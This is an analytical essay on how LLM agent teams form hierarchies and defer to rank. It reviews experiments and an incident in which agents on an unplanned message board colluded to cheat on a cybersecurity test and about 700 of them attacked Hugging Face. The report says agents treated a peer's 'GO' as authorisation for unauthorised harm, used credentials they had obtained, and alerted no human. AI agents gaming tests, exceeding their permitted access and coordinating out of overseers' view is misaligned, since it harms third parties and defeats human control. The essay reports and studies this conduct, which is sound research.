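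None of these comparisons isolates the effect of authority, because a team with a lead differs from a single agent in many ways. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two versions of a five-agent team that differed only in the manager's authority. Both versions wrote business reports on 43 laptops, and both had a manager that passed the work along. In the hierarchical version, the manager could also reject a colleague's output and require a revision, up to twice per report, while in the flat version it could only comment.

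The flat teams' reports were clearer and slightly more useful, scoring 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness against 4.62 from a panel of language models (d = 0.42, a small to moderate effect). The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. Their first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports, but revision made them worse by adding words like "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and hurts when the manager can only give opinions. Their data support the second claim better than the first, because on product specifications, the one part that could be checked against a record, flat and hierarchical teams both scored about 4.5, with no measurable difference. The earlier studies they review also conflict, with flat teams doing better on commonsense and social reasoning and a layered system doing better on reading comprehension.

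Teams may do better still if agents choose their own roles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared a coordinator that assigned every role with a procedure in which agents worked in a fixed order, read what earlier agents had finished, and then picked a role or sat out. With 16 agents, the fixed order scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. In a pilot with eight agents and a weaker model, the fixed order scored 0.724 and the coordinator 0.640. Agents in the pilot scored 0.503 when they all decided at once and saw only one another's past roles.

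This is weaker evidence against coordinators than it looks. Under the coordinator, the agents worked in parallel and couldn't read one another's results, so the fixed order may have won because its agents had more information. Also, Dochkina imposed that order on the agents. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when free to choose roles, but GLM-5 did worse, scoring 0.519 with that freedom and 0.574 with fixed roles.

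Sometimes the organisation chart hardly matters. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams, others were told which types of team to form, and in others one agent was named CEO and the rest were told to take assignments from it. The games were bad in all three versions. As the coordination argument predicts, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the shared program as groups grew from 10 agents to 80, especially with older models.

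Groups can also divide work without a boss if the parts are independent enough. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in software. The agents built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws, although a separate agent made the final decision on which findings counted. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. According to TeamDay's *Anthropic*, they had no central coordinator, only a locking system that stopped two agents from taking the same job.

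A leader may be more valuable when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when several users' agents shared a budget. Even so, a single agent that served everyone did better than one agent per user across all four environments.

### What a resemblance to a firm can show

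If agents with no assigned roles settled into a tree like a company's organisation chart, that wouldn't prove they had copied one. Where a tree performs best, agents could arrive at it by trying different arrangements and keeping what worked, without having read anything about firms. The hierarchies in Radner's and Garicano's models depend only on limited capacity and searches that take time or other resources, and AI agents face both constraints.

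Imitation would be a better explanation if agents built a chain of command where it didn't help, as in the Minecraft task. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) offers some evidence on whether language models find efficient trees, because it compares hierarchies designed by people with those designed by language models. The human designs performed best, followed by the models' designs that a critic had reviewed, and then by the models' designs without a critic.

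The models' trees were generally deeper and less even. The variance in how many subordinates each manager had was 1.48 in the human designs, 5.08 in the models' reviewed designs and 7.48 in their other designs. (The variance is 0 if three managers have three subordinates each, and 8 if they have one, one and seven.) The models evidently neither found the most efficient tree nor closely reproduced good human designs. Since they were already designing hierarchies, the result can't show whether they would have chosen hierarchy unprompted.

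The opposite inference also fails, because a tree that a designer imposed is no evidence that agents would form one. The Fermat team's lead had its rank before it acted, and would have had it even if the model had no tendency toward hierarchy. The helpers' later behaviour is more informative, because they created subtasks and took them without orders, which nobody had told them to do. If anything, that moved the team away from its organisation chart.

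Dochkina reports "spontaneous hierarchy", but the term refers to the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's work. This chain grew from one level to only two as groups went from 4 agents to 64. An agent can depend on another's work without obeying that agent, and the agents that chose their own roles kept inventing new ones for each task, so there was little lasting rank.

### Authority without esteem

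The coordination argument explains why a group would have a coordinating position, but it doesn't imply that the group will esteem whoever holds it. In the example of the 1,000 reports, swapping the agent at the top with one at the bottom would leave the delay at 30 minutes. The Fermat team's agents all ran on the same model, so if the operator had named a different agent as lead and told everyone, the helpers would presumably have followed the new one. The old lead would have lost its authority without losing any esteem, because its position had never depended on esteem.

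Dochkina's resilience tests support the same conclusion. When she removed the most central agent from groups of 32, the quality of the work recovered within one round. This suggests that the groups didn't depend on any particular member, though the tests measured output, not how highly the agents regarded each other. Replacing a human manager is usually more disruptive, because colleagues remember the old manager and may keep going to them for advice.

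Obedience doesn't require a threat, either. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, workers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so any compliance came from how the models respond to authoritative instructions. This fits Weber's definition of authority, but the prompt that established the manager's power gave the workers no reason to think well of the manager's judgement.

Garicano's specialists come closest to having status, since others consult them for their knowledge. But AI agents don't reliably defer to expertise. Infobae summarises research from Emory and Stanford in which teams of agents failed to match their most capable member even when told who the expert was. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and the problem got worse as teams grew. A large team could therefore follow all of a mediocre lead's orders while diluting its best member's advice.

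## How agents on an unplanned message board came to direct one another

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and within a day some of them were assigning work to others. No operator had named a lead or told the agents to form a team, so the case is better evidence than the designed teams of how agents behave without an assigned hierarchy.

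*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account, and reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Two of the researchers were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and used the board to look for ways to cheat on it, which led about 700 of them to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

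The agents had many different tasks, but a large share were impossible, so a general way to cheat would have helped agents regardless of their task. They had a common goal, unlike the players in a game of Chicken.

### A founder and its successor

The board's founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. On July 8, after concluding that the task was impossible, it posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. The founder apparently didn't realise it had prompted them, since it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. It had asked for help without claiming any position, and similar requests were very common on the board that evening.

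Agents began giving one another orders the next morning. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor and decided to thank it.

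The founder passed on notes and unfinished research to its successor. It had no subordinates to pass on, and nothing obliged the other agents to accept the successor, which became a coordinator through its later actions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the successor the "new boss", which overstates the handover.

The agent reasoned that too many agents were duplicating one another's work, and that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything itself. In an early message, it suggested that another agent take one part of a problem while it took the rest. Soon it was sending messages labelled as assignments, though at least one still included the word "please". By about 1 p.m. it had made 31 assignments, and it eventually made hundreds.

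The founder seems to have chosen this agent for its larger budget, which the founder's reasoning mentions. It is less clear why the other agents accepted its direction. Superior ability is an unlikely reason, since nearly all the agents ran on the same model. But an agent that would be running for a long time could follow several projects and still be there when the others reported back, and the founder's notes gave this one a head start. OpenAI set the budgets, so it had some influence over which agents could lead, even though it hadn't intended any of them to.

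### How far the orders reached

Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11, when it was less active and other coordinators were busier. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two different ways of counting assignments.

Even so, 20% is far more than an equal share. At least 76 agents had posted by the time the successor arrived, so an equal share of the assignments would have been at most 1.3%.

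The percentage of orders an agent sends is a poor guide to its reach, though. In a strict tree of 1,200 agents where every superior gives one assignment to each of its eleven subordinates, the agent at the top sends less than 1% of the total and still directs everyone. An agent's reach depends on how often its orders are passed on, and on this board, agents that accepted work from the coordinator often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

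Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. That is remarkable for an agent that nobody had appointed. Still, most of the sampled agents worked without any order from the best-known coordinator, whereas the prompts for Anthropic's Fermat team told every helper to expect work from the lead.

Research into how the test was scored, for example, had largely stopped after the first morning. The coordinator later decided that this research mattered and put a series of agents in charge of it. The coordinator told them to recruit agents with little budget left and persuade these recruits to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. One recruit produced a useful result after a dozen or more other agents had offered suggestions and files.

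Agents didn't always succeed at the work they were assigned. The coordinator also put one agent in charge of finding out why the agents' computing environments kept restarting. That agent tried many approaches but made little progress. After more waves of restarts, a different agent took up the work and built a working monitoring system.

Recruiters could put pressure on other agents but had no evident way to punish a refusal. One volunteer promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged the volunteer to keep its commitment, arguing that its own chances were already ruined and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", and appears to have gone ahead, although Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this. In a separate project, the agent that had first proposed another kind of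 risky experiment withdrew from its own turn minutes before finishing, after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

Orders also played a limited part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Only 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers had no time to check carefully how the reasons were labelled. An agent may also follow an order without mentioning it. Still, most of these agents seem to have joined because the attack suited a goal they already had.

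New coordinators emerged during the attack. One, JAN183411, took on the role after making a major technical breakthrough. This looks like prestige, since the others may have listened to it because it had proved useful. But another agent, 38148c, had made two earlier breakthroughs and still probably took at least one assignment from a coordinator, MARB051, so success evidently wasn't enough to put an agent in charge on this board.

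### Owners, holds and vetoes

Many agents used the same files and tools, so one agent's work could easily ruin another's. The agents developed rules to prevent this. An agent could own a shared item and control changes to it. Agents wrote HOLD to tell others to wait, VETO or STOP to block an action, and GO to clear one to proceed. Only about 6% of the messages that weren't files opened with a coordination label, including labels for plans and assignments. More than half of the messages shared information or ideas.

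In one case, the agents handled a rule much as people in a careful office might. A team relied on a shared file that only one member, B, was supposed to write. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that a third agent had once acted in an emergency after waiting for a while, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and said it was holding off on changes and keeping watch.

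Agents could also stop one another with a veto. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The vetoing agent's handle matches that of 38148c, the agent with the two breakthroughs. Its record may have given the veto extra weight, or the reason alone may have been enough.

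The same rules often failed. One agent saw many others violating a hold whose owner had gone quiet, but decided to keep respecting it. Another found that something it had placed on hold had changed, so its job would now run the wrong version. A third announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it. It allowed only about 40 seconds for an answer, and went ahead when nobody replied.

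Rules about who may give an order work only if agents can tell who gave it, but anyone on the board could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. CDA23, an agent coordinating much of the work that day, then announced that future GO messages would need a cryptographic signature. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the sender's posted public key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

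A signature showed that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones with that key, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. Some agents checked signatures before acting, but at least one saw that a message was signed, trusted it without checking the signature, and later reported that it had acted on signed authorisation.

Other parts of the organisation spread without orders. As the board filled up, one agent created a mailbox for itself so that its messages wouldn't get lost among everyone else's. No other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently independently, created its own mailbox and asked others to write to it. Some did, and other agents later copied the practice. Mailboxes reduced the burden of reading, as a chain of command can, but did not place any agent above another.

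### How spontaneous the hierarchy was

Many commentators treated the board as a society that had organised itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) that the agents "spontaneously organized hierarchies", and compares the founder to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. Forward Future's *OpenAI accidentally created a machine institution* stresses that no human designed or managed the group.

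The similarity of the agents supports this reading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a single internal research model, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. Agents that similar can't owe their ranks to differences in talent, and nobody gave them ranks in advance. That leaves circumstances, such as when an agent arrived, what it had read and how much budget it had left. Small differences of this sort also decided which Chicken Coop agents ranked highest, and they could have had a similar effect on the board because hundreds of agents with a common goal needed to coordinate.

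However, Patel's word "spontaneous" is too strong if it means that the agents had no preparation. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this might explain why they accepted requests and assignments from the board. Patel himself writes that in May OpenAI was training the model to work with other agents and to persist at tasks that seemed impossible. He says some agents worked out how to message one another during that training, and argues that the training rewarded the habit because it helped them score higher. A technical report by OpenAI also dates the first unexpected messaging to May.

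An agent also seems to have taken charge on an earlier board. Wijk and colleagues read a transcript from June 26 in which an agent found that board, mentioned instructions from another agent and seemed to regard that agent as coordinating. OpenAI erased those messages before the July agents started, so the later coordinators couldn't have copied them. This makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show whether the situation or training was the cause, since agents in both months may have had the same trained habits.

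Training for collaboration would explain why agents helped each other more easily than why some gave orders, since peers can collaborate too. The explanation for the orders depends on whether the training included teams in which one agent directed the rest. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this because the training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. If the training did include such teams, the agents may have rebuilt a structure that people had taught them.

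Shared boards are also becoming an ordinary way to run agents. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune he was "not so surprised" by the collaboration (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026). His company's site has a space where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared message board.

Human text is another likely source. The agents wrote about owners, teams, deadlines, phases and approvals, as people do when writing about projects at work. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay Rao wrote with AI assistance, lists learned teamwork and the imitation of roles among several explanations for the cooperation. In a discussion of *When models identify as a swarm*, a commenter suggests that the agents could have learned to call themselves a swarm from news coverage of AI bot swarms.

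The agents' vocabulary alone doesn't show that they also copied the structure. A model that learned English from people has to use human words for whatever it does, and "hold" is a sensible word for asking others to wait. Rao similarly argues that terms like "coordinator" and "authorization" may just be convenient for allocating work.

It would be stronger evidence of imitation if agents followed a procedure even where it couldn't serve its purpose. The 40-second veto window looks like an example, because the agent asked for objections but left the others no time to make any. Accepting a signature without checking it is similar. But haste or poor judgement could explain both cases, and agents sometimes used such procedures well, as D did with its countdown.

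Part of the dispute concerns language rather than causes. The Belgian mathematician Ann Dooms, in an article summarised by VUB, the university where she teaches, criticised Patel's description of civilisations as anthropomorphic. Patel replied to such criticism that it makes no sense to avoid words like "motivation" and "collaboration" when the behaviour is impossible to understand without them. Whether the agents felt anything matters little for the question of rank, because an observer can count orders and see who followed them without knowing what the agents felt. Calling the successor an Alexander is more misleading, because it suggests a conqueror whose followers owed him loyalty, and there is little evidence of anything like loyalty to a particular agent.

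### Deference to a sender or to a good reason

There was authority in Weber's sense on the board, since some agents gave orders and others carried them out. Rao takes the clearest example from OpenAI's report. An agent had recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised harm outside its task. Another agent then posted GO with a deadline, but gave no new argument for the attack. The first agent treated this as authorisation and proceeded, although no agent on the board had any right to authorise the attack.

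Much of this authority belonged to the group rather than any one member. The reluctant volunteer wrote of obeying the collective. Another agent, which had gained access to some credentials, noted that there were no holds and that the board wasn't prohibiting their use. When agents worried about what others were doing, a few raised their concerns on the board, and none alerted a human. Deference to a whole group doesn't rank its members, so these cases are evidence of obedience but not of a status hierarchy.

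Evidence that agents esteemed particular peers is harder to find. Agents congratulated one another, and one called another's discovery "BRILLIANT", but an agent can praise a discovery and still ignore the discoverer's opinion on everything else. Showing status would require evidence that agents complied more readily with a request from the coordinator than with the same request from an unknown agent.

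Wijk and colleagues don't measure this. They did have an AI model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each message changed the conduct of the agent that read it, but they report the results by project, not by sender. The most influential message on the board was a bundle of code. Agents that use code because it works are responding to its merit. Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments may likewise have done so because the assignments were sensible, since the coordinator had read the founder's notes and was trying to prevent duplicated work.

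The signatures are indirect evidence that the sender mattered, because agents who judged orders purely on content would have had no reason to check who sent them. But the agents may have checked for ordinary reasons unrelated to esteem. For example, the owner of a file knows whether anyone is using it, so a GO from the owner is more informative than one from a stranger.

The ranking also falls short on agreement and persistence. Several coordinators were active at once, with no agreed order among them. The successor's share of assignments fell by about three quarters in two days. An AI model classified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. None of them was still running after early July 12, when many agents stopped at once for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. CDA23 was coordinating by the next day. The role of coordinator thus outlasted the agents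 who had filled it, which is more typical of authority attached to a position than of respect for an individual.

AI analysis of the transcripts could have made the agents look better organised than they were. The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so if an agent described itself as part of a disciplined team, the analysis could have repeated that description as fact. Wijk and colleagues warn that their anecdotes may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

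Other gaps will be hard to fill. OpenAI removed the exact budgets from the published report, so outsiders can't test whether agents with more budget generally became coordinators. It also withdrew the main model from research use after the incident, so no one can rerun the episode with a different agent in the successor's place. The transcripts may already contain some answers. Wijk and colleagues used AI to search all of them for team structures and coordination, but didn't have time to read much of what it found.

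## How language models respond to the ranks they are told about

When an agent on OpenAI's message board followed an order, it may have done so because it respected the sender or because it found the order sensible. Researchers can separate these explanations by telling a language model that a colleague is senior or junior and keeping everything else the same. One such experiment uses a design that sociologists created to explain why people with impressive titles get their way even on matters unrelated to their titles.

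### Expectation states theory

A group working on a shared problem has to decide whose ideas to trust, often before anyone has shown any skill at it. According to expectation states theory, members form expectations of each other's competence from cues such as job titles, age and education. These expectations then affect who speaks and who yields.

Suppose a surgeon and a hospital porter serve on the same jury. The other jurors ask the surgeon for her view first, so she speaks more. They receive her suggestions more warmly, and when she and the porter disagree, he usually gives way. By the end of the day, most of the accepted suggestions are hers, so she seems to have been the better juror, even though the porter had little chance to show what he could do.

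*Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) sets out the theory. Its boldest assumption is that people treat a cue as relevant to a new task unless they have a specific reason not to. The paper cites a study of bomber crews in which pilots influenced decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. This held even when the pilot was wrong, and even when the task had almost nothing to do with flying.

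Researchers tested the theory on 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Each sergeant judged whether a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones had more black or white area. The two areas were so close that neither answer was clearly right. The sergeant then saw what was supposedly a partner's answer and made a final choice. The researchers told some sergeants that the partner was a captain and others that he was an airman third class, a much lower rank. The partner supposedly served in a distant unit, so he had no direct power of command over the sergeant.

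Sergeants who knew only their partner's rank kept their own answer in 81% of disagreements with an "airman" and 75% of disagreements with a "captain". Given how much individual sergeants varied, this gap could be due to chance. The gap was somewhat wider, at 82% against 74%, when sergeants also heard that the airman had done worse on an aptitude test or that the captain had done better. It was widest, at 88% against 74%, when the researchers added that the test predicted skill at judging rectangles.

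The experiment on its own is therefore only weak evidence that a bare title is enough. An earlier experiment with 85 junior college students, which Berger and his co-authors also describe, supports that claim better. Students yielded more to a partner from Stanford than to one from a high school. They did so to about the same degree whether or not the experimenter said that people from the better school did better at the task.

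### How a model could learn deference from text

A model in training may have to continue a hospital drama in which a junior doctor suggests pneumonia and the head of the department says it is a blood clot. The junior's next line is more likely to be an offer to order a scan than a flat contradiction. To predict such scenes well, the model has to learn that juniors tend to yield and which titles mark someone as junior. If a prompt later gives the model the junior doctor's role, it is likely to yield, whether or not it fears the department head or gains anything by yielding.

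The simplest form of the imitation explanation predicts that models will reproduce even the signs of rank that serve no purpose. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested one such sign, the use of pronouns. Earlier research had found that leaders of small groups say "we" more and "I" less than other members. The study paired agents with unequal jobs, such as a school principal and a teacher, on a shared task and counted their pronouns.

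With GPT-5, words like "I" and "my" made up 0.77% of the higher-ranked agent's words and 1.15% of the lower-ranked agent's. For words like "we" and "our", the figures were 3.71% and 3.15%. The difference was larger with GPT-4.1. It is hard to see what an agent would gain from using pronouns this way, so this is fairly good evidence of imitation. But two of the six models showed no such difference. People of lower rank also tend to adopt their partner's style of speech more than people of higher rank do, and none of the models clearly reproduced that.

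It is harder to show that models learn this deference from human writing. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. That training could teach deference by itself, because an assistant that obeys its user is already acting as a subordinate. Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of two models with and without preference training, found little difference, and concluded that persuasion and compliance effects arise mainly from the text the models first learned from and from the conversation. But all of these versions had already learned to follow instructions, so instruction training could still be the source of the deference.

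Models may also defer to rank for the sake of accuracy. In most writing, experts are right more often than trainees, so a model that had learned only this fact would defer to experts. It would still have learned this from people, but its deference would be closer to using evidence than to copying manners. Under expectation states theory, this distinction is hard to draw in humans, since people defer to those of higher rank because they expect them to be more competent.

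### Barkett's film reviews

In his film-review experiment, Barkett adapted the sergeants' experiment for pairs of agents. Some pairs were equal in rank, and others had a senior expert and a junior trainee. Each agent first gave a rating from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), then learned its partner's education, experience and other credentials, and then saw the partner's rating. In the prompt for the final rating, Barkett told each agent that considering its partner's judgement was legitimate and that only accuracy mattered.

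An agent counted as deferring if it moved more than 0.01 toward its partner's first rating. If the senior gave 0.8, the junior gave 0.6, and the junior then changed to 0.7, only the junior deferred.

In some conditions, both agents ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In others, the second agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model. The gap in the table is the second agent's deference rate minus the first's.

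| Models | Ranks in the prompts | First agent deferred | Second agent deferred | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| Identical | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| Second weaker | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| Second weaker | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
| Second weaker | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
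| Second weaker | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status. His main evidence is that the second agent deferred in 77.9% of trials when it ran on the weaker model, but in only 44.1% when the models were identical. However, the stronger agent deferred almost as often as its weaker partner, in 75.7% of trials, so capability alone produced no ranking. The agents also had little way of knowing which of them was more capable, because the prompts printed in the thesis don't include the name of the partner's model.

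A simpler explanation is that unequal models disagreed more often. Two runs of the same model probably give many reviews the same rating, and an agent cannot defer to a partner that already agrees with it. Barkett's rates are shares of all trials, including those where the agents agreed from the start. His margins of error support this explanation. For identical models with equal ranks, the 95% interval around the 1.6-point gap is 0.4 to 3.0. With about 500 trials, an interval that narrow implies that in nearly every trial either both agents changed their ratings or neither did, as would happen if both compromised whenever they disagreed.

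The same problem affects the rise in the junior agent's deference rate from 44% to 59%. The agents learned their own ranks before they first rated the review, so a senior and a junior may have disagreed more often than two equals. But this can't explain why the senior's deference rate fell from about 43% to 24%, since more disagreement would have given it more chances to defer. The clearest effect of the labels, then, is that they made the senior agent less likely to defer.

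Barkett's other evidence is that the weaker model still deferred more often when he made it senior. But GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever the prompts said about rank, whereas GPT-4.1-nano's rate halved when it became the senior partner. GPT-3.5-turbo may simply have followed its prompt less closely, in which case the result doesn't show which agent either model considered more capable.

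The gap also depended on the wording of the prompts. In a pilot whose prompts gave only credentials and descriptions of expertise, the gap was 6 points and could easily have been chance (p = .23). The 35-point gap appeared after Barkett rewrote the prompts to assign explicit ranks and state whose judgement took precedence. He reasons that models treat such a statement as an instruction about how to weigh the two ratings. If so, the junior agent may have been obeying the operator who wrote the prompt rather than deferring to its partner.

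He contrasts this with people, who he thinks respond to subtler cues. But the sergeants who knew only their partner's rank also showed a gap of just 6 points. That figure counts only disagreements, so it isn't strictly comparable.

The thesis is also inconsistent about its sample size, giving 50 trials per condition in the method section but about 498 in the results table. The larger number is probably right, because the margins of error match it. A more serious limitation is that both models are far weaker than current ones, which may respond to rank differently.

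### Requests from a boss and from a subordinate

Vijjini and colleagues tested deference in longer conversations, with more models and more realistic ranks. They used 14 pairs of jobs, including head chef and sous chef, bishop and priest, and lead developer and junior developer. Human judges saw a difference in rank in 96.5% of the pairs they checked. The agents' descriptions conveyed rank mainly through these jobs, so it is less likely that the agents were just following an instruction to defer.

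In one test, an agent tried to change its partner's mind on a subject such as health or finance. In another, it made an unsafe request, taken from a set of prompts that models should refuse. Each test had a version where the higher-ranked agent started and one where the lower-ranked agent did. GPT-5 then judged whether the partner had been persuaded or had complied.

| Model | Persuaded by subordinate | Persuaded by boss | Complied with subordinate | Complied with boss |
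|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The models complied more often with a boss than with a subordinate in every comparison. For unsafe requests, the gap was 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, which for GPT-4.1 meant complying with a boss about 60% more often. Every model still refused the boss in at least 88% of cases, so a higher rank made compliance somewhat more likely but came nowhere near guaranteeing it.

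The exact sizes are uncertain. Human raters agreed with GPT-5's judgments only about 80% of the time, although its errors may have affected both versions equally. A second table in the paper gives different figures for some of the same models. For example, it puts Qwen's compliance with a boss at 7.3%, and the gap at 1.8 points instead of 3.4. The two agents always differed in rank, so the comparison can't show whether a boss is harder to refuse than an equal or a subordinate is easier.

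The influence of rank didn't grow as the conversations went on, though it should last or grow if expectations confirm themselves. Qwen's persuasion gap shrank from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen, and GPT-5's barely changed. Vijjini and her co-authors suggest that what the agents had said began to matter more than who they were. The models reproduced the first part of expectation states theory, in which a title affects who yields, but not the feedback that is supposed to strengthen the ranking.

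Rank may also matter less to more capable models. The persuasion gap was 6.1 points for the smaller Llama model and 1.6 for the larger one, with a similar drop between small and large versions of Qwen.

### Titles against majorities

A title can lead a model away from the right answer. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six simulated colleagues, and let them answer again. When the colleagues were split, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones from 15.6% to 20.6%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers they corrected from 32.7% to 30.4%. The titles had no connection with accuracy in this experiment, so even a model that used them only as evidence of who was likely to be right would make such mistakes.

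The number of colleagues who agreed had a much stronger effect. When all six untitled colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time. Qu et al. also report that models followed titled colleagues more as the number of titles rose from one to five, by about 30 percentage points when those colleagues were right and 28 when they were wrong. But the titled colleagues all gave one answer and everyone else gave another, so each added title also meant one more colleague giving the titled group's answer. Much of the increase could be due to how many colleagues agreed rather than to their titles.

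Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, suggest that titled agents get their way because they are less likely to agree with the other agent. They had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better, a question with no agreed answer. To isolate the effect of a title, they took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title. On one dataset, when both agents were ordinary, GPT-4o's first verdict as the second agent matched the first agent's opening verdict in 91% of cases. This fell to 65% when the second agent was an "expert" and 54% when it was a "judge".

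Choi and colleagues conclude that titled agents prevail mostly because they hold their positions while ordinary agents are more willing to change theirs. This fits Barkett's data, in which the clearest effect was the senior agent's resistance. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek R1, the other model Choi and colleagues tested. Its agreement fell from 94% to between 80% and 88% on the same dataset but did not fall consistently on a second.

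They also report that titles suggesting expertise or personal respect carried more weight than formal offices, as among people. Their figures support this for GPT-4o. On the first dataset, its agreement with a judge, foreman or manager rose by less than 3 points on average in the first four turns, compared with 7 or 8 points for the other titles. With DeepSeek R1, the kind of title made little difference.

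A senior title doesn't always stop an agent from deferring to others. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in senior roles. In one task, the models decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Three vague reviews recommended one decision, and one detailed review recommended the other, which the conference had actually made. Although the models could read the whole paper, Claude Opus 5 followed the three vague reviews in 20% of cases, and GLM-5.3 did so in 71%.

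The models would have reached some of these verdicts from the paper alone. Xie and colleagues checked how often this happened and attributed 17 percentage points of the 48% average to the reviews. The reviews' effect was 47 points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Claude Opus 5. Telling the senior agents to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes reduced the average from 48% to 28%. The models were much better at resisting errors they could check. When acting as judges in court cases, they repeated a false fact planted in a lawyer's argument in only 2.9% of rulings.

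In the conference task, an "area chair" recommended a decision and a higher-ranking "program chair" made the final one. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. This may be because both agents ran on the same model and read the same material, rather than because one deferred to the other. Either way, it shows that adding a higher rank doesn't add an independent opinion. Barkett's senior agent had already given its own rating and had been told that its assessments carried the most weight. Neither was true of the chairs, which may be why their rank did less to make them keep to their positions.

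### Acting out a rank and creating one

These experiments show that language models readily act out a rank they are given, but not that they would create ranks on their own, because a researcher always decided who outranked whom. When Barkett left ranks out or made them equal, the gap between the agents almost disappeared.

That near-zero gap doesn't show that agents of equal status would stay equal. Berger and colleagues also describe how a ranking can form among people who start with equal status. Members disagree, one answer prevails, and the group comes to expect the person who gave it to be right next time. This takes several rounds and some memory of how earlier disagreements ended, and Barkett's agents had neither.

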